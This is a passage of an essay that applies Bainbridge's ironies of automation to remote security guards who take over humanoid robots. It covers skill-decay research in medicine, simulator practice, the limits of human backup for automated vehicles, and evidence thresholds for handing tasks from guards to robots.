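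According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Without practice, that operator starts to overshoot and has to correct the corrections. They also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsiness. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, since people remember best what they use often.

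Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by hand, which the next generation wouldn't have. Security companies could run into the same problem, because the guards who operate robots today have probably walked patrols themselves, but their successors may never have done so.

The two operators who share 5 calls an hour from 40 robots each handle 2.5 calls an hour, or 20 in an eight-hour shift. If better software cuts the calls fifty-fold, each operator handles one call every 20 hours. If a tenth of those calls are urgent, each operator gets an urgent one about once every 25 shifts, or five weeks of full-time work.

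Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. This applies less directly to a guard who waits for robots to call and doesn't have to watch a display, but the guard still needs to be ready when a call interrupts hours of other work.

### What recent studies of skill loss found

The closest recent tests of Bainbridge's argument come from medicine, where software now helps doctors find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. When they worked without the software, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its use became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

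A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss.

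Neither study closely matches a guard's situation, because the doctors kept doing examinations, while a guard with one call in 20 hours gets little practice. Studies of people who stop practising are less reassuring. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, 2026) had 25 medical students repeat a stitching test a year after an eight-hour course. Their median time rose from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and their errors from 42 to 56, although they kept about three quarters of the speed they had gained. When they took the test again after a short break, their speed recovered fully but the quality of their work didn't.

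Skills can also fade sooner. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes people who trained on a robotic surgery simulator and were slower and less accurate when they came back after 6 or 12 weeks. The comparison is useful because they, like security staff taking over a humanoid, were controlling a robot's arms. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* found that emergency doctors lost over 30% of their proficiency in a heart-scanning technique after six months without retraining.

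Novices probably forget faster than experts, but few studies have tested experienced people. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found that few studies set out to measure skill loss, and 81% of those it reviewed measured retention only to judge a teaching method. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly guards lose the ability to operate a humanoid. The evidence justifies regular practice but doesn't show exactly how often guards need it.

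### Practice on simulators and real robots

Bainbridge's preferred remedy was for operators to control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or to use a simulator if that was impractical. Manual control is quite practical with robots. Once a shift, a guard could take over a robot in an empty corridor for 10 minutes, pick up a shoe and close a door. This would use 2% of an eight-hour shift and raise the guard's average from 0.4 takeovers per shift to 1.4.

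This exercise also warms up the guard, which matters because the guard won't get a second attempt in an emergency. Schildt and colleagues think the lack of a warm-up may partly explain their students' poor results.

A simulator is better for events that would be dangerous or expensive to stage, such as smoke or a robot falling on someone. Cheap simulators are good enough for some skills. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Zaal, a NASA researcher who studies training for long space missions, similarly matches simple simulators and mental rehearsal to some tasks and realistic simulators to others. Guards could practise choosing between ten simultaneous calls on an ordinary screen, but they need a simulator with realistic delay and contact to practise controlling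 a humanoid's arms.

No simulator can include a fault that its designers haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. For a guard, these might include making the robot hold still, looking around before moving and sending a person early. She also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn so little on the job.

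### Whether to keep the human backup for good

One reason to keep a human backup as robots improve is that people can improvise when a robot fails in a way nobody predicted. Even a robot that has opened many doors will eventually encounter one that someone has chained shut from the inside. An update can also bring back a problem that engineers had solved. Some decisions, such as letting a stranger into a building at night, need human authority as well as skill. If many robots share the operators, a backup costs little per robot.

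A backup can look much better than it is. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on remote operation of automated cars in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* They criticise the assumption that a remote operator can easily replace a safety driver in the car, and note that some companies want one operator to supervise more than 30 vehicles. Remote operators are less aware of the situation, have a heavier workload and are less able to intervene in time. The researchers ask under what conditions anyone should use teleoperation, not only whether it is possible.

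Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* applies Bainbridge's argument to London's self-driving taxis, which still have a person in the driver's seat. It argues that a supervisor needs the expertise to recognise a mistake, the confidence to challenge it and the authority to act. A guard who takes over a robot twice a month may lack that expertise and confidence, but clients may still accept a weaker robot because a human is available to take over.

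A remote guard can't be the safeguard against failures that unfold within seconds, such as a humanoid losing its balance beside a child. Bainbridge wrote that such failures require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The remote connection also gives attackers a way in, even when no guard is using it.

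A human can also make things worse. In Austin, Waymo's car had stopped for the school bus before a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. To find out whether a backup helps, a company has to compare the guard's accuracy with the software's on the scenes sent to the guard. Suppose the software judges 99% of all scenes correctly but would judge only 60% of the uncertain ones it sends to the guard correctly. A guard who judges 80% of those correctly halves the errors on them, even though 80% is below the software's overall accuracy. If lack of practice brings the guard below 60%, the backup adds errors.

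The objections are strongest against direct control, which requires the most practice and the best connection. Speaking to people, sending help and stopping the robot are much easier to maintain. A company could therefore keep these three functions indefinitely and disable direct control for any task its guards repeatedly fail in drills.

### Evidence for reducing human control

A company should reduce the operator's control one task at a time. A robot that opens office doors reliably may still be unable to open a fire door, and being able to open both doesn't help it recognise an intruder.

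| Change | Evidence needed for that task |
|---|---|
| From direct control to remote command | 300 attempts without harm and with an acceptable success rate, while nobody can rescue the robot; it reports its own failures, and independent sensors confirm this |
| From remote command to remote advice | In varied staged incidents, the software chooses the right goal at least as often as practised guards; it rejects dangerous wrong advice; missed incidents haven't increased |
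| Back to more human control | A serious injury, a repeat failure after a fix, or a software update or new building that the company hasn't tested yet |

The limit of 300 is a minimum for tasks where a failure would do little damage. If a failure could injure someone, the company might reasonably demand 3,000. After a change, guards should keep the old level of control available for a few months and practice using it regularly, in case the robot does worse in service than in testing.

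Robots could meet the standard for opening doors fairly soon. A robot that goes through 20 doors a night makes 300 attempts in 15 nights, but the company should include every type of door in the building. The humanoid that opened the same lever-handled door 32 times in January 2026 was far short of this standard. Even if none of those attempts failed, its true failure rate could have been as high as 9%.

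Intruders are at the other extreme, since a building with one real intruder a year would need 300 years to collect the evidence. Ten buildings that each staged one intrusion a night could collect as many cases in a month, but actors don't behave like real intruders, who may panic or use bolt cutters. With enough evidence, the robot could be allowed to follow an intruder at a distance without a guard choosing its route, while the guard still decides what to say and whom to send.
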